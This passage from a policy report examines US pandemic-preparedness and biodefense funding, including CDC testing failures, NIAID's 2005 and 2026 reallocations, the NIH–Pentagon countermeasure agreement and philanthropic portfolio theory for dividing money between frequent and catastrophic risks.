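Testing went much worse, although it had gone well in the previous pandemic. *Giants on Clay Feet* (Kirchhelle 2022), a history of public health laboratories in three countries, reports that in 2009 the government developed, authorized and distributed a test for H1N1 influenza within two weeks of identifying the virus. CDC and BARDA had already invested in an influenza test that scientists could quickly adapt, and the government had stockpiled the chemicals needed to run it.

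The virus that arrived in 2020 was not influenza. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*, co-written by former HHS official Nicole Lurie, calls CDC's failure to develop a working test quickly "catastrophic". Officials could not properly track the virus in the critical first months, and early rules slowed the use of other diagnostic equipment. Germany, which had ranked lower on the index, brought in commercial laboratories early and expanded testing rapidly.

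CDC's mistake looks more like poor execution than a lack of money, but stronger state and local laboratories would have reduced the damage. Many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories bought equipment and hired staff after 2001. But Kirchhelle found that preparedness funding peaked in 2004, and some states complained that federal bioterrorism priorities drained resources from routine surveillance. By 2007, 64% of state public health laboratories reported having too few staff. After the 2008 financial crisis, more than 44,000 jobs were lost by 2010, including those of laboratory specialists and epidemiologists. Emergency H1N1 funding did little to reverse this because only a small percentage reached laboratories.

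Federal grants for local preparedness had shrunk and had not recovered either. *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) reports that hospital preparedness funding was down to $227 million by 2018. It also reports that CDC's total budget for preparedness and response fell from $1.52 billion in 2010 to $850 million in 2020. That comparison is misleading because CDC handed over the national stockpile to another part of HHS in 2018, and the stockpile's budget of roughly $600 million a year would account for most of the drop.

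Health departments therefore entered the pandemic with too few people to organize testing, contact tracing and, later, vaccination. Their data systems were also poor. In 1999, 40% of state laboratories used computers little or not at all to receive surveillance data. Twenty years later, outdated laboratory systems still slowed reporting. Officials often didn't know what hospitals needed, which contributed to supply shortages beyond the masks missing from the stockpile.

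Kirchhelle argues that the people who assessed preparedness overlooked these weaknesses because most of them came from, or had trained in, the United States or Britain. They looked for strong national centres and paid little attention to the ordinary laboratories that would have to handle a surge. This criticism of the index seems fair. The United States had an impressive national centre in CDC, but CDC depended on local departments that had been losing staff for years.

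Germany's experience is only suggestive evidence that more money would have solved the problem. Germany spent 3.3% to 3.5% of its health budget on prevention and public health from 2000 to 2015, while the American share was about 2.7% in 2014. But Americans spend far more on health care per person, so their smaller share may have amounted to just as much money per person. Germany's advantage may have been that it funded local services steadily and let them make their own decisions.

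### Which kind of spending paid

This table classifies the earlier spending by purpose, following Sell and Watson's distinction where it applies:

| Earlier spending | Purpose | Result in the COVID-19 pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| NIH research on spikes and mRNA | Dual-purpose, or ordinary disease research | Essential to the vaccines |
| DARPA's RNA programme | Dual-purpose | Helped Moderna develop its technology |
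| BARDA's Zika award | Natural disease | Helped Moderna develop its technology |
| Adaptable influenza test | Pandemic influenza | Did not provide a coronavirus test |
| CDC grants to health departments | Dual-purpose | Left many departments short of staff and data |
| Hospital preparedness grants | Dual-purpose | Did not prevent shortages |
| BioShield's anthrax, smallpox and botulism products | Dedicated | No use against a coronavirus |
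| BioWatch | Dedicated | No use against a virus spreading between people |

The dedicated programmes contributed almost nothing, but COVID-19 was not a fair test of them. A large anthrax attack in 2020 would have made the same purchases look wise and the mRNA research look irrelevant. The pandemic does show that dedicated programmes carry a large opportunity cost when the emergency is not one they were designed for.

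Dual-purpose programmes produced both the best and the worst results, so a broad purpose isn't enough to make a programme useful. One difference between them is how long the work lasts. Once scientists had learned how to stabilize a spike protein, the knowledge stayed available at no further cost, and with billions of dollars in emergency money they could use it to make vaccines within months. Health departments could not use emergency money to build up experienced staff nearly as fast. Funders therefore have a reason to pay for staff before a crisis, even if they expect much more money once it begins.

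### Politics, trust and existing illness

Another explanation for the American death toll is that preparedness budgets mattered less than politics, trust and the population's health. The study by Ledesma and colleagues provides good evidence for this. Of all the categories on the index, "risk environment" had the strongest link with excess deaths, and it was the only one linked to them under all three sets of death estimates. Countries with more effective governments and greater public confidence in them did better. The United States ranked 30th for risk environment among the 57 high-income countries.

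The details of the American response fit this account. States followed different policies, and officials gave the public conflicting messages. Millions of people believed false claims about the vaccines and refused vaccination. More than 20 state legislatures reduced health officials' emergency powers. Americans also had much higher rates of chronic illness than people in many other countries, which made infection more dangerous.

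These factors probably explain much of the gap between the United States and other rich countries, but the size of their effect is uncertain. Countries with effective governments also tend to have higher incomes, better hospitals and more public trust, and comparing countries can't easily separate these effects. The evidence on trust is also mixed. Ledesma and colleagues found that public confidence in government was associated with fewer deaths, but trust in the government's health advice was not after they adjusted for income.

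Distrust does not explain everything that went wrong either. CDC's test failed in the first weeks of the pandemic, before there was a vaccine to refuse. Chronic illness is also partly linked to public health budgets, because health departments work to prevent it between emergencies, but preparedness programmes paid for little of that work.

Trust matters to a funder even if spending can't reliably increase it, because a vaccine prevents few deaths among people who won't take it. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* recommends that programmes developing vaccines and drugs also study whether people will accept them. After spending $29.2 billion on mRNA doses, the government would have had good reason to fund that research even if the findings helped persuade only a small share of the people who refused them.

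## Two reallocations of infectious-disease research money, 2003 to 2005 and 2026

Most of NIH's direct spending on mRNA vaccines before the pandemic came from one institute, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). It pays scientists, mostly at universities, to study everything from HIV to food allergies. Twice in 25 years, its leaders have changed which threats they want studied. After 2001 they moved towards microbes that terrorists might use, and in January 2026 they announced a move towards the diseases Americans have now. Critics accused them of neglecting common diseases the first time and future outbreaks the second.

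### The microbiologists' letter of 2005

In March 2005 the journal *Science* published an open letter to Elias Zerhouni, the director of NIH. Richard Ebright, the Rutgers microbiologist who also criticized the spread of bioweapons laboratories, organized it, and more than 750 researchers signed. They complained that NIH was diverting money from research that mattered for public health to research that mattered mainly for biodefense. As evidence they counted the grants NIAID had awarded before and after the attacks of 2001:

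| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | 2001 to January 2005 | Change | Change in grants per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Model microbes | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |

Model microbes are species such as laboratory strains of *E. coli*, which scientists study to learn how bacteria work in general.

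NIAID replied two weeks later in *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). It objected, among other things, that the two periods differ in length. The first covers five fiscal years and the second only four years and four months, so the second would contain fewer grants even if NIAID had kept awarding them at the same rate. The last column of the table corrects for this, assuming that NIAID awarded grants evenly through the year, and still shows declines, though smaller ones.

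NIAID also objected to how the signatories had classified grants. They had searched grant summaries in CRISP, a public database, for the names of particular microbes, and a summary can mention plague even if the project doesn't study the plague bacterium. This probably inflated the figure of 497. But the same method produced the figure of 33, so it can't explain a fifteenfold rise unless scientists had started to mention plague more often. They may well have, since anyone applying for a grant after 2001 had a good reason to. In that case, part of the rise came from a change in how scientists described their work rather than in what they studied.

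The objection about review panels is stronger. NIH sends grant applications to panels of scientists called study sections, and the signatories had looked at grants from only four of them. According to NIAID, the number of panels reviewing its applications on bacterial physiology rose from 21 in 2000 to 30 by 2004. If applications moved from the four panels to newer ones, the signatories' count would fall even if NIAID supported as much of this research as before. NIAID's own count, across all the panels, rose sharply in 2003, but it appears to include biodefense grants, so it doesn't show whether ordinary bacteriology grew or shrank.

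### What NIAID's own figures show

The institute also published its budget and the number of research grants it was supporting. These figures cover all its work, including HIV and immunology, so they can't settle a dispute about bacteriology alone, but they are still much better evidence than the count from four panels.

| Fiscal year | Non-biodefense budget ($ millions) | Biodefense budget ($ millions) | Non-biodefense grants | Biodefense grants |
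|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,744 | 33 | 3,168 | 82 |
| 2001 | 1,999 | 42 | 3,242 | 95 |
| 2002 | 2,153 | 187 | 3,398 | 190 |
| 2003 | 2,445 | 1,162 | 3,478 | 491 |
| 2004 | 2,542 | 1,600 | 3,376 | 741 |
| 2005 (grants estimated) | 2,646 | 1,658 | 3,280 | 887 |

NIAID argued that the biodefense money was "additive", meaning it came on top of what other research would have received. The administration had decided to give the money to some agency, and if NIH had not taken it, the Defense Department or Homeland Security would have.

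Biodefense accounted for $1,471 million of the $1,964 million by which NIAID's budget grew between 2002 and 2005, or about three-quarters. That share could reflect diversion from other research, but biodefense would also account for most of the growth if NIAID were right and Congress added money only because of the anthrax letters, in which case other research lost nothing. A better test is to compare NIAID's other research with research elsewhere in NIH, and it did not fall behind. From 2002 to 2005 NIAID's non-biodefense budget grew by 23%, while the non-biodefense budget of NIH as a whole grew by 17%. Congress might have given all of NIH more if it had not been paying for biodefense, but a planned doubling of the NIH budget ended in 2003, and growth would probably have slowed anyway.

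The grant counts are less favourable to NIAID. The number of non-biodefense grants rose until 2003 and then fell by almost 6% in two years. Between 2002 and 2005 NIAID added 697 biodefense grants, while the number of other grants fell by 118.

NIAID blamed the fall on inflation in the cost of running grants while its budget was nearly flat. The average non-biodefense grant did rise, from about $426,000 in 2003 to $495,000 in 2005, but that 16% increase was far more than general inflation over those two years. The figures don't show why. NIAID may have chosen to make larger awards, or the rush of new money may have raised the price of skilled staff and laboratory space for everyone.

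The table may also understate the change in new awards. NIAID awarded 845 non-biodefense grants in 2004, but the table lists 3,376, so it evidently includes every grant still running. Such a count falls slowly even if new awards drop quickly. The signatories counted awards, which is one reason their numbers look so much worse.

But the science changed less than the label "biodefense" suggests. Before 2003, NIAID paid for much of its research on anthrax and plague from general microbiology funds. It then moved this work to the biodefense budget, which freed money for other grants. The biodefense list also included more than 50 organisms, among them influenza and drug-resistant tuberculosis. NIAID reports that its outside funding rose by 270% for salmonella research and 560% for shigella research between 2000 and 2004, and it attributes much of the increase to biodefense money. Both bacteria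 cause common intestinal infections, and the signatories themselves had listed them as important to public health. NIAID gave only percentages, though, so the starting sums may have been very small.

### The anthrax vaccine bill of 2003

NIAID's claim that the biodefense funds "did not and will not divert resources" from other infectious-disease research was not quite true, as an episode two years earlier shows.

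*The growing pains of biodefense* (Birmingham, 2003) reports that the administration urgently wanted a new anthrax vaccine and told NIAID to pay for its development and for 25 million doses. Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, arranged with the White House budget office to add $250 million to his budget. Congress then removed the money because it did not think NIH should be buying medicines, but the administration still expected Fauci to obtain the vaccine. He called this "an unfunded mandate". NIAID had to pay the bill, by then $233 million, from its existing funds.

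Birmingham reports that Fauci diverted all $233 million from existing grants, but Fauci's own explanation suggests that much less came from non-biodefense research. He spread the cost over 2003 and 2004. Half of the first year's share would come from the biodefense budget and half from AIDS and other non-biodefense research, while all of the second year's share would come from biodefense. If he split the cost equally between the two years, non-biodefense research lost about $58 million, or 2.4% of its 2003 budget.

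Even this small amount affected many laboratories. NIAID shortened the projects it funded in 2003 by six months, so a five-year grant lasted four and a half years and researchers had to compete for renewal sooner. Mario Stevenson, an HIV researcher at the University of Massachusetts, said the change affected almost everyone with a NIAID grant. Alex Strongin, whose team was working on drugs against anthrax toxin, had asked for five years and got three and a half. Doug Richman, who directed an AIDS research centre in San Diego, said a similar adjustment had forced him to close it for a period in 2002. He complained that nobody could see which cuts in other programmes were paying for biodefense.

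New money for one threat can therefore leave less money for other programmes if it comes with a required task. Congress could withdraw the $250 million with one decision, but NIAID still had to deliver the vaccine. Fauci expected BioShield to take over such purchases and prevent this from happening again.

### Where the scientists went

Congress can increase a research budget in a year, but training a microbiologist takes much longer. Most of the people who did the new biodefense research therefore had to come from other fields, at least at first.

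NIAID made it easier for researchers to move into biodefense. Choi reports in *NIH awards $350 million for biodefense and emerging diseases research* that eight new regional centres received five years of funding without the preliminary data that NIH normally requires. Some scientists worried that inexperienced reviewers would give the money to inexperienced researchers. Ariella Rosengard of the University of Pennsylvania, one of two researchers in the country known to have worked on a true smallpox protein before the attacks, applied for biodefense money and got none, though one rejection doesn't prove that the reviewers chose badly. Alfred Sommer, a public health dean, told Birmingham that the money would "draw lots of folks to the party". He expected many of them to contribute little, but thought some bright people would make a career of it.

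Many scientists seem to have responded to the biodefense money. In 2004, NIAID funded 25.9% of biodefense applications and 23.5% of others. Given the number of awards, it must have received about 1,220 biodefense applications and 3,600 others, so about a quarter of all applications were for biodefense. In 2000, biodefense had accounted for only 2.5% of the institute's grants. We would expect such similar success rates if scientists moved into biodefense, or relabelled their work, until money was hardly easier to get there than elsewhere.

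This supports the signatories' complaint that investigators were leaving other fields more strongly than their complaint about money. NIAID reasonably answered that these scientists were still studying infectious disease and could move again when needed. When SARS emerged, for example, influenza researchers were well placed to work on it. But when a bacteriologist moves from pneumonia to anthrax for five years, pneumonia research still loses five years of that person's work.

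To fix this, the signatories proposed that the same panels judge biodefense and basic microbiology. NIAID said this already happened when scientists proposed their own basic research. But for projects it had specifically requested, NIAID used special panels and biodefense money kept separate from other funds. This protected the rest of the research budget, but it also meant that a malaria researcher with a better idea could not win the biodefense money, so nobody had to ask whether the next dollar would do more good against malaria or anthrax.

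### The case for present diseases

In January 2026 Taubenberger, Powers and Bhattacharya proposed new priorities for NIAID in *The new vision from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases*. Jeffery Taubenberger led NIAID at the time, and Jay Bhattacharya is the director of NIH. They say that for about 25 years NIAID had divided its work into three parts: HIV; biodefense and pandemic preparedness; and everything else. They proposed replacing these with two priorities: infectious diseases that affect Americans now, and disorders of the immune system, such as allergies. HIV would remain part of the first, but biodefense and pandemic preparedness would no longer be a separate priority.

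They argue mainly from the burden of disease. Nearly 40,000 Americans acquire HIV each year, common infections kill or sicken tens of thousands, and allergies and autoimmune disorders are becoming more common. NIAID's preparedness work did not prevent COVID-19 or spare the United States one of the highest rates of excess death in the developed world. Nobody can predict the next pandemic, they say, so the best way to prepare is to get better at preventing and treating the infections people already get. Their example is seasonal influenza, for which current vaccines don't work as well as they should.

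There is good evidence that research on ordinary diseases also prepares us for new ones. The technique for stabilizing the coronavirus spike protein came from work on a common childhood infection. A better influenza vaccine would help every winter and could be invaluable in an influenza pandemic.

Taubenberger and colleagues also discuss drug-resistant infections. They cite NIH research in which 94% of the deaths involved microbes that existing drugs can kill in laboratory tests. Doctors may have diagnosed these patients too late, or the patients may have been too weak to recover. If so, research on faster diagnostic tests or on strengthening the body's defences could save more lives than another drug against resistant bacteria. This gives a funder some idea of what additional money might achieve, which figures on a disease's total burden do not.

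Their plan would also end NIAID's support for any experiment that could endanger large populations. This addresses the old objection that research on dangerous microbes can create the threat it is meant to prevent, but NIAID could stop funding those experiments without dropping pandemic preparedness.

The argument from COVID-19 is much weaker. Taubenberger and colleagues acknowledge that NIAID was not directly responsible for lockdowns or mask rules. It also did not run hospitals or public testing, and politics, trust and chronic illness strongly affected the number of deaths. NIAID's job was research, and its research helped produce effective vaccines in less than a year. Taubenberger and colleagues don't weigh this success against the failures or ask how many more people might have died without the preparedness work. That question matters more than whether the work prevented the pandemic.

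Preparing only by studying common infections would also leave a gap. Hardly any Americans caught SARS or MERS, so a strict rule of studying only current diseases would have left almost no money for research on those coronaviruses. Research on the childhood infection might still have gone ahead, but researchers also had to show that the same technique worked on coronaviruses.

Taubenberger and colleagues give no budget figures, so it is difficult to say how much research the new strategy would end. Some of that research could continue under another name. For example, influenza counted as biodefense in 2005 and now counts as a common infection.

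### From the website order to the Pentagon agreement

In February 2026, NIAID was ordered to remove "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its web pages. *Nature* obtained emails about the order, and Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'* republished its findings. Four employees spoke to *Nature* anonymously, according to CIDRAP, and outside experts warned that the change would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

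The order to delete words from the institute's website probably discouraged some scientists from proposing preparedness research, even though the deletions themselves didn't stop any experiments. Scientists look to the institute for clues about what it will fund. After 2001, they had an incentive to propose such research.

*DOW, NIH Ink Agreement to Advance Medical Countermeasures Development* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Bhattacharya signed an agreement in early August under which NIH could pay the Pentagon to work on the same subjects. Robert Kadlec signed for the Department of War. He had overseen the anthrax vaccine purchases at HHS, and he now runs the Pentagon office responsible for chemical and biological defence policy.

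The agreement lets NIH transfer money to Kadlec's office, which will hire companies and laboratories to develop medical countermeasures for pandemic influenza, emerging diseases, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The text repeatedly mentions treatments, diagnostic tests and protective equipment but not vaccines, although a clause about "other medical countermeasures" could cover them. NIH has the final say over products for civilians, and Kadlec's office over products for troops. NIH can also pay for the Pentagon staff who manage the projects. The agreement runs until September 30, 2036, but either side can leave with 180 days' notice.

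It doesn't specify an amount. Ars Technica's *NIH to use part of its budget* (2026) cites reporting by *Nature* that the Pentagon wanted up to a third of NIAID's $6.6 billion annual budget, or $2.2 billion, and was told to settle for about 10%, or $660 million. The anthrax vaccine bill of 2003 took about 3% of NIAID's budget in each of two years, so even 10% would be a much larger share, and it could recur for a decade.

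### What critics and defenders said

Congress learned of the agreement only the following month. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, revealed it on September 3 in *Defense Officials Attempt to Raid NIH Funds to Cover Department of Defense* (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, 2026). She demanded that the administration end it immediately, arguing that Congress had provided the money for research on diseases such as influenza, malaria and HIV, and that the Pentagon already had its own countermeasure programmes. Senator Murray's office objected that Congress should decide on such a transfer through the normal budget process.

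DeLauro also linked the agreement to the cost of the war with Iran, but that seems unlikely to be the main motive. Common Dreams reports that the Pentagon put the cost of the war at about $37.5 billion, and $660 million would cover less than 2% of that. The money would matter far more to Kadlec's office, which receives less than $2 billion a year, according to *Inside the DoW’s Raid on NIH Funds* (Donovan, 2026).

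Cole Donovan works for Science Fight Club, an advocacy group that opposes the agreement. He points out that the agreement sets no spending limit and that its wording covers all of NIH, even though its title names only NIAID. He calculates that at most almost half a trillion dollars could move over ten years, but that would take NIH's entire budget, which nobody has proposed. The missing limit is still a flaw, especially because the public can see much less of the Pentagon's spending than of NIH's.

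Bhattacharya denied that the agreement would take money away from research. He said NIAID would lead the work and all of it would be "100% aligned with our public health mission", according to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense*. Tom Cole, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, responded on September 4 in the committee's *Cole Corrects Democrat Falsehoods on Interagency Transfers* (2026). He said that "not one dollar has been transferred" and that Bhattacharya had promised not to spend basic medical research money on unrelated Pentagon work.

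These assurances don't rule out a large transfer. No money moves until NIH places an order, so it isn't surprising that none had moved a month after the signing. A drug for pandemic influenza is not "unrelated" to medical research, so Bhattacharya could keep his promise and still transfer hundreds of millions of dollars. When Donovan wrote on September 10, the government had not released any orders showing what NIH would buy or how much it would pay.

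There is a reasonable case for some kind of agreement. The Pentagon's contracting staff are experienced and helped buy the COVID-19 vaccines. Ars Technica also reports that NIH has struggled to award grants quickly enough to spend its budget, and transferring money that would otherwise go unspent takes little from researchers. But BARDA already exists to take products through late development. If NIH is awarding grants too slowly, it would be better to fix that than to send the money elsewhere for ten years.

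The agreement is also hard to reconcile with the strategy Bhattacharya helped write in January. He may have wanted NIAID to concentrate on present diseases while the Pentagon took over preparedness, which would be a coherent division of labour, but NIAID would still be paying for preparedness while training fewer scientists in it. NIH has promised a technical team to oversee the Pentagon's projects, and this will become harder if the people with the right knowledge leave the field.

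### Ebola and the cost of changing direction

In mid-May 2026, four months after the new strategy appeared, an outbreak of Ebola disease began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By early September the country had 6,686 confirmed cases, and CIDRAP described the outbreak as the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak in history. NIAID had a new acting director by then, John Powers, one of Taubenberger's co-authors. By December 2 the number of confirmed cases had almost doubled to 12,550, and 6,209 people had died, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The virus was still spreading in 44 of the 69 health zones it had reached. In late November the African Union's health agency and WHO estimated that the response across the continent would need $1.58 billion through May 2027, according to Xinhua's *Ebola cases surpass 12,000 in DR Congo as outbreak remains acute* (2026).

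NIAID's change of strategy did not cause any of this. Research it dropped in January could hardly have produced a treatment by May, and the immediate obstacles are mostly practical. Fighting makes some areas dangerous, there are too few workers and hospital beds, and health teams track only about 80% of patients' contacts, short of their 95% target.

The outbreak does show that a rule based on present American disease can neglect important research. Almost no Americans have Ebola, so research on it would receive very little. Bioterrorism may have been a poor reason to study Ebola, but the biodefense approach kept the research from being judged on American deaths alone, because Homeland Security had declared Ebola a material threat. If NIAID drops biodefense as an aim, it needs another way to support research on diseases that are rare in the United States but could become much more common.

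Recent events seem to have influenced both shifts more than estimates of risk did. The first followed the anthrax letters. The second followed a pandemic but moved money away from preparing for pandemics, the opposite of what research on salience would lead us to expect. Taubenberger and colleagues begin with the public's loss of trust in NIAID over COVID-19 rules. People can evidently remember a disaster vividly and still turn against the institutions that were supposed to protect them from it.

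Changing direction like this is expensive, because scientists need years to learn about a microbe and build the specialized laboratories to study it. Some of those who moved into biodefense after 2001 have spent two decades on it. If they have to leave, NIAID loses much of what it paid for, and it will have to pay again if a future director wants them back. Dropping a whole field also ends its best projects, so it would make more sense to cut the weakest first and stop when the next one looked more valuable than the research that would replace it.

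NIAID could also have made the change gradually. In 2004, it awarded 845 non-biodefense grants, a quarter of all the non-biodefense grants it was supporting. At that rate of turnover, an institute can redirect about a quarter of its grants each year as old ones finish. It would have time to see which skills were disappearing and keep some of them.

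## How philanthropic portfolio theory divides money between rare and frequent harms

Both times NIAID changed direction, its leaders decided which threats mattered without publishing any estimate of what another dollar would achieve against each. Some private funders try to make that comparison. The best documented of them is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It pays for malaria prevention, where it can estimate the lives saved each year, and for work against engineered pandemics that may never happen. From 2014 to November 2025, it directed more than $4 billion, working closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

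### Grants that will probably fail

Coefficient Giving tries to maximize expected value, the average of possible results weighted by their probabilities. Its *Hits-Based Giving* compares two $1 million grants. One would certainly prevent 500 deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The expected result is the same, so the two are equally promising. A funder who reasons this way will make many grants that fail and rely on a few large successes, or "hits". In an earlier account of the approach, Open Philanthropy said it was willing to support work with more than a 90% chance of failure.

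The historical case for hits-based giving includes the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of research on the contraceptive pill. These examples show that enormous successes happen, but not how a typical portfolio of risky grants performs, because people remember the successes. Coefficient Giving admits to some failures. After COVID-19 it paid for advocacy for pandemic preparedness, but most of the government funding that the advocates proposed never came. It also suspects that its estimates are more often too high than too low, which gives it a practical reason to prefer safer grants when the expected values look similar.

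It is also harder to tell whether grants to prevent rare catastrophes worked. A funder of risky science eventually finds out which grants were hits. For example, Coefficient Giving began making large grants to David Baker's protein-design laboratory in 2017, and Baker won a Nobel Prize in 2024. But a funder who tries to cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 250 to 1 in 255 will almost certainly see no catastrophe, whether or not the grant worked. The comparison to venture capital, which supporters of hits-based giving like to make, fails here because investors learn which companies made money.

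### The equal-marginal-return rule

Expected value tells a funder how to compare two grants. Dividing a whole budget also requires knowing how quickly the good opportunities run out.

Suppose a funder with a budget *B* spends *x*ᵢ on threat *i*. Let *f*(*x*) describe how benefits grow with spending, and let *w*ᵢ be the threat's expected loss multiplied by its tractability, meaning how readily money reduces it. The funder wants to maximize

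*w*₁*f*(*x*₁) + *w*₂*f*(*x*₂) + … + *w*ₙ*f*(*x*ₙ), where *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ = *B*.

The marginal return on threat *i* is *w*ᵢ*f*′(*x*ᵢ), where *f*′ is the slope of *f*. If this is higher for one threat than for another, moving a dollar to the first increases the total benefit. Each dollar moved lowers the return on the first threat and raises it on the second, because returns diminish. The funder should stop when the marginal returns on every threat that gets money are equal, say to *m*. (A threat can rightly get nothing if even its first dollar would return less than *m*.)

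What this means for the budget depends on the shape of *f*:

- If returns are logarithmic, *f*(*x*) = ln *x* and *f*′(*x*) = 1/*x*. Setting *w*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ = *m* gives *x*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ/*m*, so each threat's share of the budget is proportional to *w*ᵢ.
- If benefits grow with the square root of spending, *f*(*x*) = √*x* and *f*′(*x*) = 1/(2√*x*). Setting *w*ᵢ/(2√*x*ᵢ) = *m* gives *x*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ²/(4*m*²), so each share is proportional to the square of *w*ᵢ.

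Both are cases of a general formula. If *f*′(*x*) = *x*^(−η), where η measures how fast returns diminish, shares are proportional to *w*ᵢ^(1/η). Here is how a budget divides between two threats when the first has three times the weight of the second:

| Returns | η | Fall in marginal return when spending doubles | Share to first threat | Share to second threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
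| Square root | 0.5 | 29% | 90% | 10% |
| Open Philanthropy's 2021 model of GiveWell | 0.375 | 23% | 95% | 5% |

Dividing money in proportion to expected loss is exactly right if returns are logarithmic and the threats are equally tractable. If returns diminish more slowly, the larger threat should get more than its proportional share.

The shape of *f* also determines how much a mistaken probability matters. Suppose two threats seem to have equal weight, so each gets half the budget, but the true chance of the first is a quarter of the estimate. Its share should have been 20% with logarithmic returns, or about 6% with square-root returns.

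*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains where such curves could come from. Suppose opportunities follow a power law, with a few extremely good and many mediocre, and a funder takes the best first. The amount it can spend before the marginal return falls to *q* is then proportional to *q*^(−α), where a larger α means the very best opportunities are scarcer. The marginal return is therefore proportional to spending raised to the power −1/α, so η = 1/α. The post reports that Open Philanthropy treated returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. But nobody has measured the curve well for most causes, and one reader pointed out that if other donors have already taken the best opportunities, those left may all be about equally good.

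*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes equalizing marginal returns as one of Open Philanthropy's two key frameworks. The other rates a cause by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. The two fit together well because importance and tractability correspond roughly to *w*ᵢ, and spending on a neglected cause is still low, so the slope of *f* is steep.

The funder sets a "bar", the lowest return it will accept. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* measures benefits in units equal to the value of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and counts a year of healthy life as 100,000 units. One example is a cheap scanner to detect lead in paint. The estimate multiplies the chances that the scanner proves accurate, that regulators use it and that manufacturers then remove the lead. The project would cost $350,000 and save an expected 23,000 years of healthy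 life, a return of around 6,500 units per dollar, compared with a bar of about 2,000 at the time.

### Why altruists and investors diversify

The word "portfolio" comes from finance, where Harry Markowitz gave diversification its mathematical basis in *Portfolio Selection* (1952). Markowitz's investor wants a high expected return but dislikes variance, the usual measure of how widely returns vary around their average. Suppose two shares each have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20%, and their returns are unrelated. Splitting the money equally between them keeps the expected return at 5% but reduces the standard deviation to about 14%. If the two shares always moved together, the standard deviation would stay at 20%.

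An altruist who cares only about expected value gets no benefit from the lower variance. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* points out that a philanthropist has no equivalent of going bankrupt. An altruist with constant returns should therefore put everything into the single best cause, however uncertain it is. Diminishing returns make it worth spreading the money, because the second $100 million spent on one threat may achieve less than the first $100 million spent on another.

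The basic rule for dividing money depends on how soon each field runs out of good projects. It doesn't include correlation between threats, which is central to Markowitz's portfolio theory, so "don't put all your eggs in one basket" is a poor argument for an AI safety funder to use.

Variance can still matter indirectly. A foundation that fails repeatedly may lose donors or staff, and one that funds only one cause learns little about its own judgement. These are reasons to be cautious about very large bets, but much weaker ones than an investor's fear of ruin.

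### How other donors change the best grant

The slope of *f* depends on everyone's spending, so a funder has to apply the rule to the total, including what others give. Suppose two threats have weights of 3 and 1, returns are logarithmic, and a funder has $100 million. If nobody else gives, the funder should put $75 million into the first threat and $25 million into the second. If other donors spend $100 million on the first threat and nothing on the second, the combined $200 million is best divided $150 million to $50 million, so the funder should give $50 million to each. If others spend $300 million on the first threat and nothing on the second, the funder should give everything to the second, even though it has only a third of the first's weight.

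A grant may also free other donors' money for other projects, if it is so good that they would have made it themselves. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, models this by treating funders who agree with one another as a single budget with one minimum standard of cost-effectiveness. Under that model, a donor who pays for an outstanding project that the group would have funded adds only one more project that just meets the standard. But the model depends on funders agreeing about what is cost-effective, which is less realistic for AI safety, where companies, governments and foundations have different aims.

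How much a funder should spend now also depends on how much donors are expected to give later. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment for the year to GiveWell, which recommends well-tested global health programmes, from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that Coefficient Giving expects Good Ventures and other funders to have much more to give in later years, and that it makes sense to spend more now because the best opportunities will then be harder to find. Coefficient Giving also halved its cost-effectiveness bar for global health and wellbeing from about 2,000 to 1,000, which means it will pay up to about $100 for a year of healthy life instead of $50.

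The size of the increase is consistent with the formula. With logarithmic returns, halving the bar doubles the amount worth spending. With the η of 0.375 that Open Philanthropy once used for GiveWell, halving the bar multiplies that amount by more than six, and the commitment rose almost sixfold. The close match is partly luck, since GiveWell has other donors. Coefficient Giving's new bar is roughly 4.5 in GiveWell's units, while GiveWell's was 6, so money Coefficient Giving spends at its bar would still do more good at GiveWell.

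Spending early is risky because the expected money may never arrive. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) acknowledges that the money depends on volatile assets and on how much of their value the owners choose to give away. Without it, organizations that hired during the surge may have to cut staff, much as health departments did when federal preparedness grants shrank.

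### Separate budgets for different worldviews

Coefficient Giving compares health and income programmes with each other, but in 2021, as Open Philanthropy, it explained that for farm animals and the far future it used "worldview diversification" instead of a single scale. A worldview is a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. Coefficient Giving now has four: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and a worldview that includes animals. The split between frequent failures and rare catastrophes is largely the split between the first two.

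Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016), the original argument by the organization's co-founder, gives diminishing returns as one of two main reasons for funding several worldviews. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, and spending ten times as much on any of them does only twice as much good. If an ordinary worldview produces one unit of good with a tenth of the budget, the best produces five. Putting the entire budget into the best produces ten units, while splitting it equally produces 5 + 9 = 14.

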